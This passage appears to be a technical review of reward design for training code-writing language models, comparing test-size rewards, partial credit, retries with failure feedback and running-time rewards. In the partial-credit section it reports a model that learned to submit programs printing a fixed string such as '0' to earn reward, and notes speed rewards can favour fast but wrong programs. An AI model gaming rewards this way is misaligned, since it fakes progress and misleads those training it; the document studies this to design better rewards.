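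The loosely trained model's success is also less clear than its score suggests. The crash was probably harmless, because this code can only fail that way if two bars occupy the same cell, which valid inputs don't allow. But because of the crash, the model never measured how long the simulation takes. If 200,000 one-cell bars fall from the top row of a grid with 200,000 rows, the simulation makes about 4 × 10^10 moves, which would take Python over an hour. The program passed, so LiveCodeBench's tests for this problem probably don't include a case like this. If they did, the program would have timed out, and neither model would have solved the problem.

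### Largest Palindrome Divisible by K

The second problem is to find the largest n-digit palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) that is divisible by k. n can be 100,000, and k is between 1 and 9.

Checking palindromes from the largest down can take far too long to finish. For k = 5, the palindrome must start and end with 5, because a 0 at the end would mean a 0 at the start. A search down from 999…9 would first have to check every palindrome that begins with 9, 8, 7 or 6, and for n = 100,000 there are 4 × 10^49,999 of them.

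Dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones, needs far fewer steps. Each digit in the first half also appears in the second half, so choosing it has a known effect on the remainder when the number is divided by k. A program can work outwards from the middle, recording which remainders the inner digits can bring to zero. It then chooses digits from the outside in, always taking the largest one that still allows a final remainder of zero. That takes at most 50,000 positions × 9 remainders × 10 digits = 4.5 million steps, or about half a second in Python.

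Both models begin with brute force and see it time out. In the printed transcripts, the strictly trained model then switches to dynamic programming, while the loosely trained one submits the slow code. Over five attempts each, the strict model solved the problem once, timed out three times and gave one wrong answer. The loose model timed out all five times.

### Whether each model falls back on what its reward favoured

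Zheng and colleagues interpret the two cases as opposite responses to a failing plan. In each case, the model switches to the kind of method its reward favoured. The loosely trained model falls back on a slow method that gives the right answer, while the strictly trained one looks for a fast method even if it may be wrong.

This fits the rewards, since R_2 accepts a slow simulation and R_∞ rejects it whenever the tests include a large enough input. Falling back on a slow simulation would therefore have earned the strict model little reward in training.

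The evidence is limited, though. The researchers picked both problems from those that only some models on the line between the endpoints solve, so we should expect a contrast. The difference on Falling Bars is hard to explain by chance. If both models solved the problem half the time, five successes for one and five failures for the other would occur in about one of 512 comparisons, and any other shared solve rate would make it rarer. Even across 123 hard problems, we would expect at most 0.24 such cases. But this shows only that the strict model is worse at Falling Bars, and the explanation for why rests on one transcript per model.

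The difference on the palindrome problem could easily be chance. If both models solved it on 10% of attempts, there would be about a 39% chance that one would succeed once in five attempts and the other not at all. The strict model also timed out on three of its five attempts, so it didn't reliably find a fast program.

Zheng and colleagues also write that the loose model stopped because it had used up its tool budget, but it submitted after its third call, and the limit was six. If the model still had calls left, it could have kept working but submitted a program it had already seen time out. That would support the researchers' interpretation better than an exhausted budget does, since a model with no calls left can do little except submit what it has.

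To test whether the pattern is general, someone could go through every transcript, find the first tool result that shows the plan is failing, and count what the model does next. There are 1,230 transcripts, from five attempts by each of the two models at each of the 123 hard problems.

| What the tool result shows | Expected more often from the loose model | Expected more often from the strict model |
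|---|---|---|
| A fast program gives a wrong answer | It switches to a slower, simpler method | It repairs the program or tries another fast method |
| A slow program exceeds the time limit | It submits the program anyway | It switches to a faster method |

The count should include two models trained with the same reward but different seeds, to show how much these choices vary by chance. The models may also be in different situations when a test fails. For example, one may have used more of its calls. To rule this out, the experimenter could give both models the same transcript up to the failed test and compare how they continue.

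Even a clear result would explain only part of the trade-off. In pure reasoning, the models can't run code before they submit, yet the strict reward still led to fewer timeouts and more wrong answers. The difference in that setting must come from which algorithm the model generates first or from how it evaluates a plan without testing it.

### Skill or inclination

Judging by the transcript, the strict model probably failed at Falling Bars because it didn't try to write the simulation, not because it couldn't. The simulation is a few dozen lines of simple loops, much easier than the segment tree the model wrote on its first call. The model also still submitted programs that were too slow on the palindrome problem, so training had not stopped it from using slow methods altogether.

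The loose model's failure on the palindrome problem is harder to interpret. Dynamic programming takes more insight than simulation, and five failed attempts could come from a model that can't do it or from one that rarely tries. More attempts would help distinguish the two. If the model produced a correct fast program 1% of the time, 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

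Changing the prompt would test more directly whether the models differ in inclination or skill. Someone could ask the strict model for the simplest correct program regardless of speed, and ask the loose model to estimate its program's running time before submitting. If the difference between them mostly disappeared, it would be a difference in inclination. It would be a difference in skill if the loose model identified its program as too slow but still couldn't write a faster one.

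Zheng and colleagues lean towards explaining the difference by inclination rather than skill. They describe reinforcement learning as sharpening each model towards a particular kind of solution, and mixing the models' weights as a way to vary which kind the resulting model tends to produce. But over a long training run, a difference in inclination can become a difference in skill. A model that rarely attempts dynamic programming during training gets few rewards for doing it well, so it has little chance to improve.

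### Faster programs among the correct ones

The failure counts also don't reflect changes in programs that pass. Extrapolating past the strict endpoint to α = 2 made correct programs 1.14 times faster over 141 shared problems, and 1.30 times faster on those that took more than a second.

These gains are small compared with what a better algorithm can achieve, such as the ten-thousandfold saving from sorting in the smallest-difference problem. A 1.30-fold speedup cuts a 2-second running time to 1.54 seconds, which changes the verdict only if the program was already close to the limit. An average of this size could come from small speedups on most problems, such as from reading the input faster, or from a much better algorithm on a few.

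The comparison probably understates how much speed changes along the line, because it can only include problems with correct programs on both sides. It leaves out problems where a slow program times out and a fast one passes, which is where the gain is largest. The gain at α = 2 also comes with a lower solve rate, since that setting is outside the range where the solve rate stays nearly flat.

### Which problems the mixed models solve

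The set of problems the models solve changes a good deal, even though the solve rate stays flat. Zheng and colleagues followed each of the 123 hard problems along the line of mixed models, from α = −2 to α = 3.

| Group | Share | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at every α | 24.4% | 30 |
| Solved at some values of α only | 47.2% | 58 |
| Never solved | 28.5% | 35 |

The middle group is partly an effect of sampling. Suppose ten mixed models each make ten attempts at a problem, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Each model then has a 65% chance of solving it at least once. The chance that all ten do is only 1.4%, and the chance that none do is almost zero. The problem would almost always fall in the middle group, even though the models were equally good at it.

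The overlap between models is better evidence that the weights matter. Two models' overlap is the number of problems both solve divided by the number at least one solves. Models with neighbouring values of α overlap by more than 80%, and the overlap falls steadily with distance to about 55% between α = −2 and α = 3. If two models solve 60 problems each, an overlap of 80% means that each solves about 7 that the other doesn't, and 55% means about 17. Chance alone would lower the overlap equally for close and distant pairs, so it can't explain the decline.

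Some of the decline may come from the models at the extremes breaking down and leaving many answers unfinished. If one model solves 60 problems and another solves 40, their overlap can't exceed 67%, even if the stronger model also solves all 40. But the extrapolated models do solve some problems that no interpolated model solves. The best single model solves 66 of the 123 problems, the interpolated models together solve 79, and adding the extrapolated models raises the total to 88.

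The balance between timeouts and wrong answers also shifts on the problems that no model solves, so the change in how the models fail does not come only from solving some new problems and no longer solving others.

### Pooling five models

If different models solve different problems, dividing a fixed number of attempts among them can solve more problems than giving every attempt to one model. Suppose one model solves problem A on 5% of its attempts and problem B on 0.1%, and another model has these rates reversed. With 250 attempts per problem, either model alone almost certainly solves its better problem but has only a 22% chance of solving the other, so on average it solves 61% of the problems. If each model instead makes 125 attempts per problem, the pair solves both problems over 99% of the time.

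Zheng and colleagues tested this by pooling five models from the line, some interpolated and some extrapolated. On the hard problems, the pool's pass@250 was 3.3% higher than the best single model's with the same number of attempts (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.5%). If these are percentage points, the gain is about four problems. A pool of five models that were all interpolated gained less.

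A high pass@250 is of limited use to someone who may submit only a few programs. The extrapolated models add wrong answers as well as new solutions, so with few submissions the pool can do worse than the best single model. The remedy is to run all 250 programs on the public example tests first and submit only those that pass. With this filter and a single submission, the pool beat the best single model by about two percentage points. Public tests are usually small, so the filter should catch many wrong answers but few slow programs. It would therefore work better for models beyond the strict endpoint than for those beyond the loose one.

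The 3.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best pool using the same problems they used to measure the gain. With 11 models, there would be 462 possible pools of five but only 11 single models, so the best pool has more chances to look good by luck. The confidence interval comes from resampling the problems, which doesn't by itself correct for this selection.

They therefore also tested the chosen pools on newer hard problems, released from February to May 2025. The pools still beat the best single model, but only with enough attempts and submissions. Pools chosen on the newer problems did better. The comparison favored the single model, because the researchers picked it for its results on the newer problems but had fixed the pools in advance.

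The comparison is based on the number of programs written, so the pool takes more computing time than a single model if the extrapolated models reason for longer. The pool also requires two training runs instead of one. Testing a pool of models trained with one reward and different random seeds would show how much of the gain comes from the difference between loose and strict rewards, and how much from combining several models.

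## Partial credit and retries after failure

Mixing and pooling both start from finished models. Zheng and colleagues also changed the training, to see whether using more information from the same tests could reduce both timeouts and wrong answers. In one experiment, programs earned partial credit for passing the smaller tests. In the other, the model got its failed programs back with a summary of the test results and tried again.

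### Partial credit by test size

The stepped version has six size thresholds, and a program earns one sixth of the reward for each one it passes. The all-pairs program in Python passes every test of up to 10^4 characters and fails larger ones. It therefore passes three thresholds and scores 3/6 = 0.5, while the sorting program passes all six and scores 1.

This score is the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards:

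R_partial(y) = [R_2(y) + R_3(y) + R_4(y) + R_5(y) + R_6(y) + R_∞(y)] / 6.

The two are equal because the rewards are nested. A program that passes exactly j of the six thresholds passes the j loosest ones, so j of the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, and their average is j/6.

Partial credit ranks slow but correct programs above wrong ones. In the earlier group of 16 attempts, one was fast and right, seven were slow and right, and eight were wrong. If the slow programs score 0.5 and the wrong ones 0, the average is 4.5/16 = 0.28. The fast program gets a credit of +0.72, each slow one +0.22 and each wrong one −0.28. Without the fast program, the model could still learn from the group, whereas under the strict reward it would learn nothing.

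But each of these credits is just the average of what the program would get under the six separate rewards, because the partial-credit reward averages those rewards and Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group average. A slow program gets +0.50 under each of the three loosest rewards and −0.06 under each of the three strictest, which averages to +0.22. Averaging six separate runs still wouldn't reproduce the partial-credit run, because their models would change in different ways and write different programs.

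### The geometric mean of six policies

Zheng and colleagues explain why partial credit might stay on the frontier with the earlier formula for training with a penalty of strength β on distance from the starting model. A policy here means the probabilities that a model gives to the programs it could write. If p_0 is the starting policy, the best policy for reward R_k alone is

p_k(y) = p_0(y) × e^(R_k(y)/β) / Z_k,

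where Z_k is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy for partial credit follows in four steps.

1. Put the average of the six rewards into the same formula: p_partial(y) ∝ p_0(y) × e^((R_2(y) + … + R_∞(y))/(6β)).
2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this equals p_0(y) × [e^(R_2(y)/β) × … × e^(R_∞(y)/β)]^(1/6).
3. Since p_0(y) is the sixth root of p_0(y)^6, each of the six factors can take one copy of it: [p_0(y)e^(R_2(y)/β) × … × p_0(y)e^(R_∞(y)/β)]^(1/6).
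4. Each factor is now Z_k × p_k(y). The Z_k are the same for every program, so they drop out when the probabilities are rescaled: p_partial(y) ∝ [p_2(y) × … × p_∞(y)]^(1/6).

The last expression is the geometric mean of the six best policies, rescaled to add up to 1.

The earlier example with three kinds of program shows the effect. Suppose the slow program passes under the three loosest rewards only.

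| Programs | At the start | Best policy, three loosest rewards | Best policy, three strictest rewards | Best policy, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fast | 20% | 33% | 43% | 39% |
| Right but slow | 20% | 33% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong | 60% | 33% | 43% | 39% |

For the slow program, the geometric mean is √(0.333 × 0.143) = 0.218, which becomes 22% after rescaling. Every figure lies between the loose and strict ones. The formula also approximates an equal mix of two models' weights, so partial credit should give roughly the same result as mixing. Zheng and colleagues also draw this connection for cases where the weights change only slightly.

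They present the calculation as intuition, not proof, because their training had no such penalty. The difference matters because, as β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring programs, so partial credit and the strict reward would have the same ideal result wherever the model can write a fully correct program.

A geometric mean can also produce a new policy outside the range of the old ones. Suppose one policy is right 40% of the time, slow 55% and wrong 5%, and another is right 40%, slow 5% and wrong 55%. Their rescaled geometric mean is right 55% of the time, because it favours programs that both policies write often. Partial credit could therefore have moved the model off the frontier, and only an experiment could show whether it did.

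Zheng and colleagues ran that experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model in pure reasoning. The model trained with stepped credit was on the existing frontier. Its reward signal was smoother during training, but its final solve rate was no better.

They also tried a continuous version. If s is the length in characters of the smallest test that a program fails, the program scores

(log₁₀ s − 2) / 4

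for s between 10^2 and 10^6, 0 for smaller s, and 1 if it passes everything. A program that first fails at 100,000 characters scores 0.75. This version landed on the frontier too, in a slightly worse position. One possible reason is that it barely separates nearly correct programs from correct ones, since a program that first fails at 900,000 characters scores 0.99.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exact formula doesn't matter, and that both versions fell short because neither indicates why a program failed. A slow program and a buggy one get the same score if they first fail on the same test.

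### Credit for the share of tests passed

Other researchers give partial credit without sorting tests by size. *MiMo* (2025) groups tests by how often models pass them, following the subtask scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its stricter scheme gives credit for a difficulty level only if the program also passes all easier levels, much like the stepped credit above. The simplest scheme is the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes.

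Li and colleagues compared a pass-rate reward with a binary reward on three models, keeping everything else fixed. They trained for 768 steps and averaged the results over LiveCodeBench and a set of LeetCode problems.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
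| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward sped up early learning in the first of these comparisons, but the advantage faded. Pass@1 ended up about the same in three comparisons and lower in the fourth, and pass@16 was about two points lower in all four. Giving hard tests more weight, as in MiMo, didn't help, and neither did switching to the binary reward after 256 steps.

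The pass rate gave detailed feedback. Among groups with any differences in reward, more than three quarters had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues tested what the model learned from these scores, using their 392 problems with no successful attempt. They applied a single update based on pass rates and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. Its probability barely rose. Attempts within the same group often pushed the model in opposite directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

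In 225 of the 392 groups, the update rewarded a program with a fundamentally wrong approach and penalised one that needed only a small fix. In one problem, the program must find, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that multiplies everything together and then divides passed 84% of the tests before it timed out, so it got high credit. Training therefore favoured it over a program that had a more useful approach but failed every test because of a logical error.

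The all-pairs program would also score 84% on a suite of 25 tests with only four large inputs, so a pass rate can act like a loose reward if most tests are small. But pass@k doesn't separate timeouts from wrong answers, so these results can't show where the models would lie on the frontier.

Partial credit can also reward programs that make no attempt at the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), a small Qwen 3 model earned a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. It learned to submit "drafts" that printed a fixed string such as "0", and it solved fewer problems than a comparison model. Credit that rises in steps with test size is harder to exploit this way, because a program must pass all the smallest tests to score anything.

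*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that partial credit can work if the reward corrects for the number of easy tests, which otherwise outweigh the few hard ones. Its method, VeRPO, makes this correction as training proceeds and adds a reward for passing the whole suite. Li and colleagues reweighted tests using fixed difficulty groups, so their negative result doesn't rule out VeRPO. But even with corrected weights, a slow program and a buggy one get the same score when they fail the same tests.

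### A second try with the failed program

Zheng and colleagues turned each failed attempt into a new problem so that the model would get more than a score. The new prompt contains the original statement, the failed program, a summary of its test results, and brief advice. The advice is to look for edge cases and off-by-one errors if the answer was wrong, or to consider a better algorithm or data structure if the program timed out. The prompt leaves out the hidden tests' inputs and expected outputs.

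The model then makes new attempts, and training scores them like attempts at any other problem. A successful repair earns no credit for the original attempt, so the model isn't rewarded for failing first on purpose.

The extra attempts could help by themselves, because they give the model more practice on problems it fails. In a control run, the model therefore made the same number of retries from a prompt without the failed program or the test results.

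| Setting | Measure | Ordinary training | Retries only | Retries with failure information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, pure reasoning | Solve rate, all problems | 61.5% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| | Solve rate, hard problems | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| | First-try repair, hard problems | 14.1% | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| 32B, tool use | Solve rate, all problems | 64.5% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| | Solve rate, hard problems | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
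| | First-try repair, hard problems | 15.5% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| 7B, pure reasoning | Solve rate, all problems | 45.7% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| | Solve rate, hard problems | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| | First-try repair, hard problems | 7.4% | 7.9% | 9.7% |

First-try repair is the share of failed programs that the model fixes on its first attempt after seeing the failure information. It improved over the control in all three settings, most clearly for the larger model in pure reasoning. Some improvement is expected because only one of the three models had practised on such prompts. Each model also repairs its own failures, which may differ in difficulty across models.

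The gain in solve rate is less certain. In pure reasoning, the larger model gained 1.4 points over the control. Solve rates in the earlier three-seed runs had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance, which is half the gain. The gain also came almost entirely from easy and medium problems. On hard problems, where this model shows the trade-off, the solve rates were 30.8% and 30.9%.

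Zheng and colleagues report that both kinds of retry reduced timeouts compared with ordinary training, but only retries with failure information also reduced wrong answers. Reducing both would improve on the trade-off between them. On hard problems, however, the total failure rate was 69.2% for the control and 69.1% for retries with failure information, so timeouts or format errors must have replaced nearly all the wrong answers that the information removed relative to the control.

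The information may also have made the model's attempts less varied. On hard problems, pass@5 was lower than the control's in all three settings: 45.8% against 48.4%, 52.9% against 54.8%, and 28.0% against 29.2%.

### Whether the reason for the failure is what helps

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that failure information helps. Its method, SDPO, runs the model over its own attempt again with feedback added to the context, such as an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt from the same group. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability according to how the feedback changes the model's prediction of that token. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can therefore penalize the particular line that was wrong.

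With Qwen3-8B, SDPO solved 48.8% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when every token in an attempt got the same credit, so giving tokens different credit explains only part of the gain. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also found that SDPO beat GRPO, and that its own feedback-based method did slightly better than both.

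But the reason for the failure wasn't enough by itself. Hübotter and colleagues trained with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Test output and error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Test output helped a great deal when the model also had a correct program to compare with. Also showing the failed attempt made the results worse, because the model stuck too closely to it. Zheng and colleagues used a repair prompt that includes the failed program but no correct one, which may explain both the modest gains and the lower pass@5.

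Some evidence suggests that general advice can help as much as a correct diagnosis. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested a small code model on programs that control a simulated robot arm. The model recovered from 85.3% of failures within five retries when it got advice matched to the failure, 86.1% when the advice came from a different kind of failure on the same task, and 68.3% when it got no advice. However, the advice was coarse, and the model had not been trained on such feedback.

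Zheng and colleagues did not test mismatched feedback. If their control prompt left out the general advice along with the program and test results, the advice could account for part of the gain. Their experiments support the narrower claim that partial credit did not help and that failure information improved repair.

A model can learn to use accurate feedback, however. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) trained Llama 3.1 models to revise their programs after seeing results on the public tests. When the trained models got results from an unrelated problem instead, they repaired far fewer programs. On the first attempt, the trained models printed fewer wrong answers than before but exceeded the time limit more often. They had trained on DeepMind's CodeContests, which has few large inputs, so slow programs could pass its tests, and feedback during training did not make up for this.

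## Rewards that measure running time

The rewards based on test size check only whether a program finishes within its limit. With a two-second limit, a program that takes 0.1 seconds scores the same as one that takes 1.9. A reward that measures running time would score the faster one higher, and it could push a model towards fast programs whatever the limit. Chambon and colleagues tested dozens of such rewards. The simple ones either barely sped programs up or made more of them wrong.

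### Why running time is hard to reward

A program's measured time depends on what else the machine is doing. When Chambon and colleagues re-ran unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model, a program's average rank among human solutions had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. On a separate cluster that isolates each program, the standard deviation was about 2 points.

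Even the separate cluster sometimes failed. During one run, it returned no clear result for many programs over about 80 training steps. The training system re-ran these programs locally and, because local times were unreliable, counted the ones that passed large tests as timeouts. The average reward in that period was 0.02, compared with 0.34 over the whole run.

Small tests make the noise worse because starting a program and collecting its result takes a roughly fixed time, about 50 milliseconds in these experiments. A shift of that size would be at least half of the measured time in 76% of program runs on LiveCodeBench. A 50-millisecond delay can reverse the order of two programs that need 20 and 60 milliseconds, but not of two that need 1 and 3 seconds.

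Chambon and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, DMC-Optim, from DeepMind's CodeContests. For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and the researchers kept a test only if correct human solutions agreed on its output. They added about 430,000 correctness tests and 353,000 large speed tests. Of the 12,275 original problems, 2,723 passed the checks, and 1,302 of those had large tests on which the running times of human solutions differed enough to rank programs. They used 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. The slowest 1% of the large tests take at least 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds for the original tests.

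Ranking a new program against human solutions also requires comparable times, and the cluster's speed had changed since the researchers timed the human solutions. They corrected the stored times with

current time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds.

The correction shortens long stored times and lengthens very short ones. For example, it changes 2 seconds to 1.31 and 0.1 seconds to 0.116. It raised the correlation between stored and fresh rankings from 0.54 to 0.96.

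Even if running time were measured perfectly, rewarding speed could still favor programs that are fast because they are wrong. A program that prints "0" and stops will run faster than nearly every correct solution.

### A score for programs that are correct and fast

Chambon and colleagues evaluate models with a score called p_τ, the share of attempts that are correct and among the fastest τ% of human solutions. They time each program on the large tests, rank it among the human solutions on each test, and average the ranks. The average gives the program a place q(y) on the problem's leaderboard, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. An attempt counts towards p_τ if

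c(y) = 1 and q(y) ≤ τ/100,

where c(y) is 1 if the program passes every correctness test and never prints a wrong answer on a large test. For example, a correct program in 80th place out of about 200 has q = 0.4. It counts towards p_50 but not p_30.

p_100 ignores speed and counts a program even if it times out on large tests, so it is closer to the share of attempts that aren't wrong than to the solve rate. The difference between p_100 and p_50 is the share of attempts that are correct but in the slower half. If p_50 rises while p_100 stays the same, fast programs have replaced slow ones with no increase in wrong answers, which would move the model beyond the correctness-efficiency frontier instead of along it.

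The score is slightly unfair to models trained for speed. A bug that appears only on large inputs goes undetected if the program times out first, so the tests detect more of a model's bugs when its programs finish more of the large tests.

### Which rewards preserve correctness

The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model after 10,000 training steps. In the last four rows, a program counts as fast if its average rank is within the fastest 30%.

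| Reward | p_100 | p_50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Running time in seconds, for correct programs only | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Some reward for correctness, more if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| One pass-or-fail reward for both | 46.2% | 31.3% |

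Repeated runs suggest that two single runs must differ by about 2 points before the difference is likely to be more than chance.

Better tests improve both scores a little, but rewarding correctness alone doesn't teach a model to write fast programs. The clearest example is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, whose p_100 rose from 49.2% to 54.8% between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training on the original tests, while its p_50 fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

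Rewarding the running time in seconds lowered the smaller model's correctness by nearly 4 points compared with the improved tests alone, and its gain at p_50 was within the noise. This reward gave wrong programs no credit for speed, so such credit can't explain the loss. The loss may come from measuring time in seconds, since a one-second difference is huge on some problems and trivial on others, a problem that ranks avoid.

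The remaining designs differ mainly in how they treat programs that are right but slow, or wrong but fast. Here are their rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the sum weights correctness and speed equally.

| Program | Speed only | Added | Both required | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right but slow | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong but fast | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
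| Wrong and slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong, and 4 of them are fast. With the added reward of 0.5 for speed, the average reward is 4 × 0.5/16 = 0.125, so each fast, wrong program gets a credit of +0.375 and becomes more probable. The model learns to write fast, wrong programs for problems it can't solve. A reward that requires both correctness and speed avoids this, because all 16 attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

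If this explanation is right, the added reward should do less harm to a stronger model, because such a model has fewer groups without a correct program. Consistent with this, p_100 was 10.4 points lower with the added reward than with the combined one for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.9 points lower for CWM (68.3% against 70.2%).

A reward that requires both correctness and speed has the same drawback as the strict reward. If 4 attempts are correct but slow and 12 are wrong, all 16 get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. In the same case, the correctness-first reward, which Chambon and colleagues call "two-gate", gives each correct attempt +0.375 and each wrong one −0.125. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two designs score within 2 points of each other on both measures.

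Grading speed more finely didn't help. When the two-gate reward rose continuously with rank, p_100 stayed at 47.6%, but p_50 fell from 29.8% to 24.3%. Chambon and colleagues think that coarse categories filter out timing noise, because a small measurement error changes the reward only if the program is close to a boundary between categories.

### Time limits taken from human solutions

The combined reward can also use a time limit for each test instead of a ranking. In one version, the limit is a percentile of the human times on that test. If the limit is the 30th percentile, a program must be about as fast as the fastest 30% of human solutions on nearly every test.

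These limits reduced correctness by roughly 17–27% relative to a comparable run with a different reward. After 5,000 steps, the models scored 31.0% to 35.5% at p_100, against 42.9% for that run. They showed no clear gain at p_50, where they scored 19.4% to 21.5% against 21.1%. Chambon and colleagues stopped these runs early because in too many groups of attempts, every attempt received the same reward.

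Limits of this kind can be stricter than they look. Suppose half of the human solutions use a method that is fast on odd-numbered tests and slow on even-numbered ones, and the other half use a method with the opposite pattern. The 30th-percentile limit then comes from the first method on odd tests and from the second on even tests, so every human solution exceeds the limit on about half of the tests.

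The researchers first chose the best 80% of human solutions overall, then set each test's limit at the slowest time among them, so every chosen solution could meet all the limits. This gave 45.0% at p_100 and 29.3% at p_50. With the best 20%, the scores fell to 39.2% and 26.6%, so very strict limits reduce correctness even when a human solution can meet them all.

### Whether these rewards break the frontier

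Chambon and colleagues conclude that the combined and two-gate rewards make programs faster without making them less correct. How well this holds depends on the model.

| Reward | Qwen 7B: p_100, p_50 | Qwen 32B: p_100, p_50 | CWM 32B: p_100, p_50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5%, 18.0% | 54.8%, 21.1% | 69.8%, 30.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9%, 20.6% | 60.0%, 28.7% | 71.5%, 35.6% |
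| Combined, top 30% | 46.2%, 31.3% | 55.7%, 39.6% | 70.2%, 50.4% |
| Two-gate, speed in steps | 47.1%, 27.5% | 59.3%, 37.6% | 71.2%, 49.0% |
| Combined, tests under 2 seconds | 46.9%, 29.2% | 48.2%, 31.2% | 70.5%, 49.1% |

The paper mostly compares the combined reward with training on the original tests. In that comparison, the combined reward improves correctness slightly for all three models. But the combined reward also uses the improved tests, so the fairer comparison is with the second row. There, correctness falls by 0.7 points for Qwen 7B and 1.3 points for CWM, both within the noise. The 4.3-point drop for Qwen 32B is probably real, although the paper doesn't report the noise for this model.

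With improved tests alone, 31.3% of Qwen 32B's attempts are correct but in the slower half. The combined reward cuts this to 16.1%. Of the 15.2-point drop, 10.9 points go to fast programs and 4.3 to failures. The two-gate reward cuts it by 9.6 points, with 8.9 going to fast programs and 0.7 to failures. So on this measure the two-gate reward gains speed with almost no loss of correctness, while the combined reward only partly avoids the trade-off. Choosing between the two rewards is a smaller trade-off of the same kind, because the combined one scores 2 points higher at p_50 but 3.6 points lower on correctness.

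The reward in the last row counts only large tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average, and it combines correctness and speed in one pass-or-fail score. It did well with the smaller model and with CWM, but it lowered Qwen 32B's correctness by nearly 12 points. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no design that worked on the smaller model collapsed on a larger one.

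The slowness that p_50 measures may not be the kind that causes timeouts. The human solutions on the leaderboard are correct submissions, so a program in the slower half may still run well within a contest's time limit. Speeding up such a program would raise p_50 without preventing any timeouts.

Much of the speedup seems to be of this kind. Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest correct programs from two CWM models, one trained for speed and one for correctness on the original tests. The speed-trained model's program was faster on 200 of the 224 problems where the times differed. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then classified the reasons in 174 cases. Faster reading and writing of data accounted for 47% of cases, and small savings, such as tighter loops, for 34%. In just 13% of cases, the speed-trained model used an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size, which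 is the kind of improvement that usually turns a timeout into a solution. The classifier may have missed some of these improvements, because it tended to fail on the less obvious cases.

The test problems may also be ones where the trade-off is weak. Some of the rewards on DMC-Optim closely resemble those of Zheng and colleagues, because they count large tests only up to a maximum length and apply a time limit to each. Raising that maximum from a thousand characters to ten million increased p_50 from 20.0% to 28.6%, while p_100 changed from 46.7% to 45.6%, which is within the noise. So even a reward based on test size barely reduces correctness here. One reason may be that these rewards always include the full set of correctness tests, whereas a loose reward in Zheng and colleagues' experiments drops every test above its threshold. Another may be that p_100 averages over problems of all difficulties,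 and the rise in wrong answers was concentrated on hard ones.

LiveCodeBench's hard problems measure correctness better because Chambon and colleagues removed the time limits there, so nearly every failure is a wrong answer or a format error. CWM solved 29.8% of attempts after training on the original tests, 26.9% with the improved tests and 25.8% with the combined reward. Most of the drop comes with the improved tests. Adding the new correctness tests without the large speed tests lowers the score to 27.3%. The speed reward accounts for about 1 point.

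For Qwen 32B, the results on all LiveCodeBench problems match those on DMC-Optim. The model scored 51.9% with improved tests, 49.1% with the combined reward and 52.3% with the two-gate reward. The two-gate model's median correct program was also faster than that of the model trained on the original tests in 75% of the problems compared.

These results don't show where the speed-trained models would fall on Zheng and colleagues' plot of timeouts against wrong answers. Both groups started training from the same CWM weights, so someone could run both sets of models on the same hard problems, with large tests and contest time limits, and count the timeouts and wrong answers. Until then, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a well-designed reward can make correct programs faster with little or no increase in wrong answers.

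### Other ways to combine correctness and speed

A reward that simply adds separate scores can produce a mixture of very fast and very slow programs. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to improve a program over several rounds, using measurements of its time and memory. The reward adds scores for format, correctness and improvement over the previous round's program. The table compares the running times of the model's programs on 300 problems with those of human solutions.

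| Result | Before training | After training, eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |
| Within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
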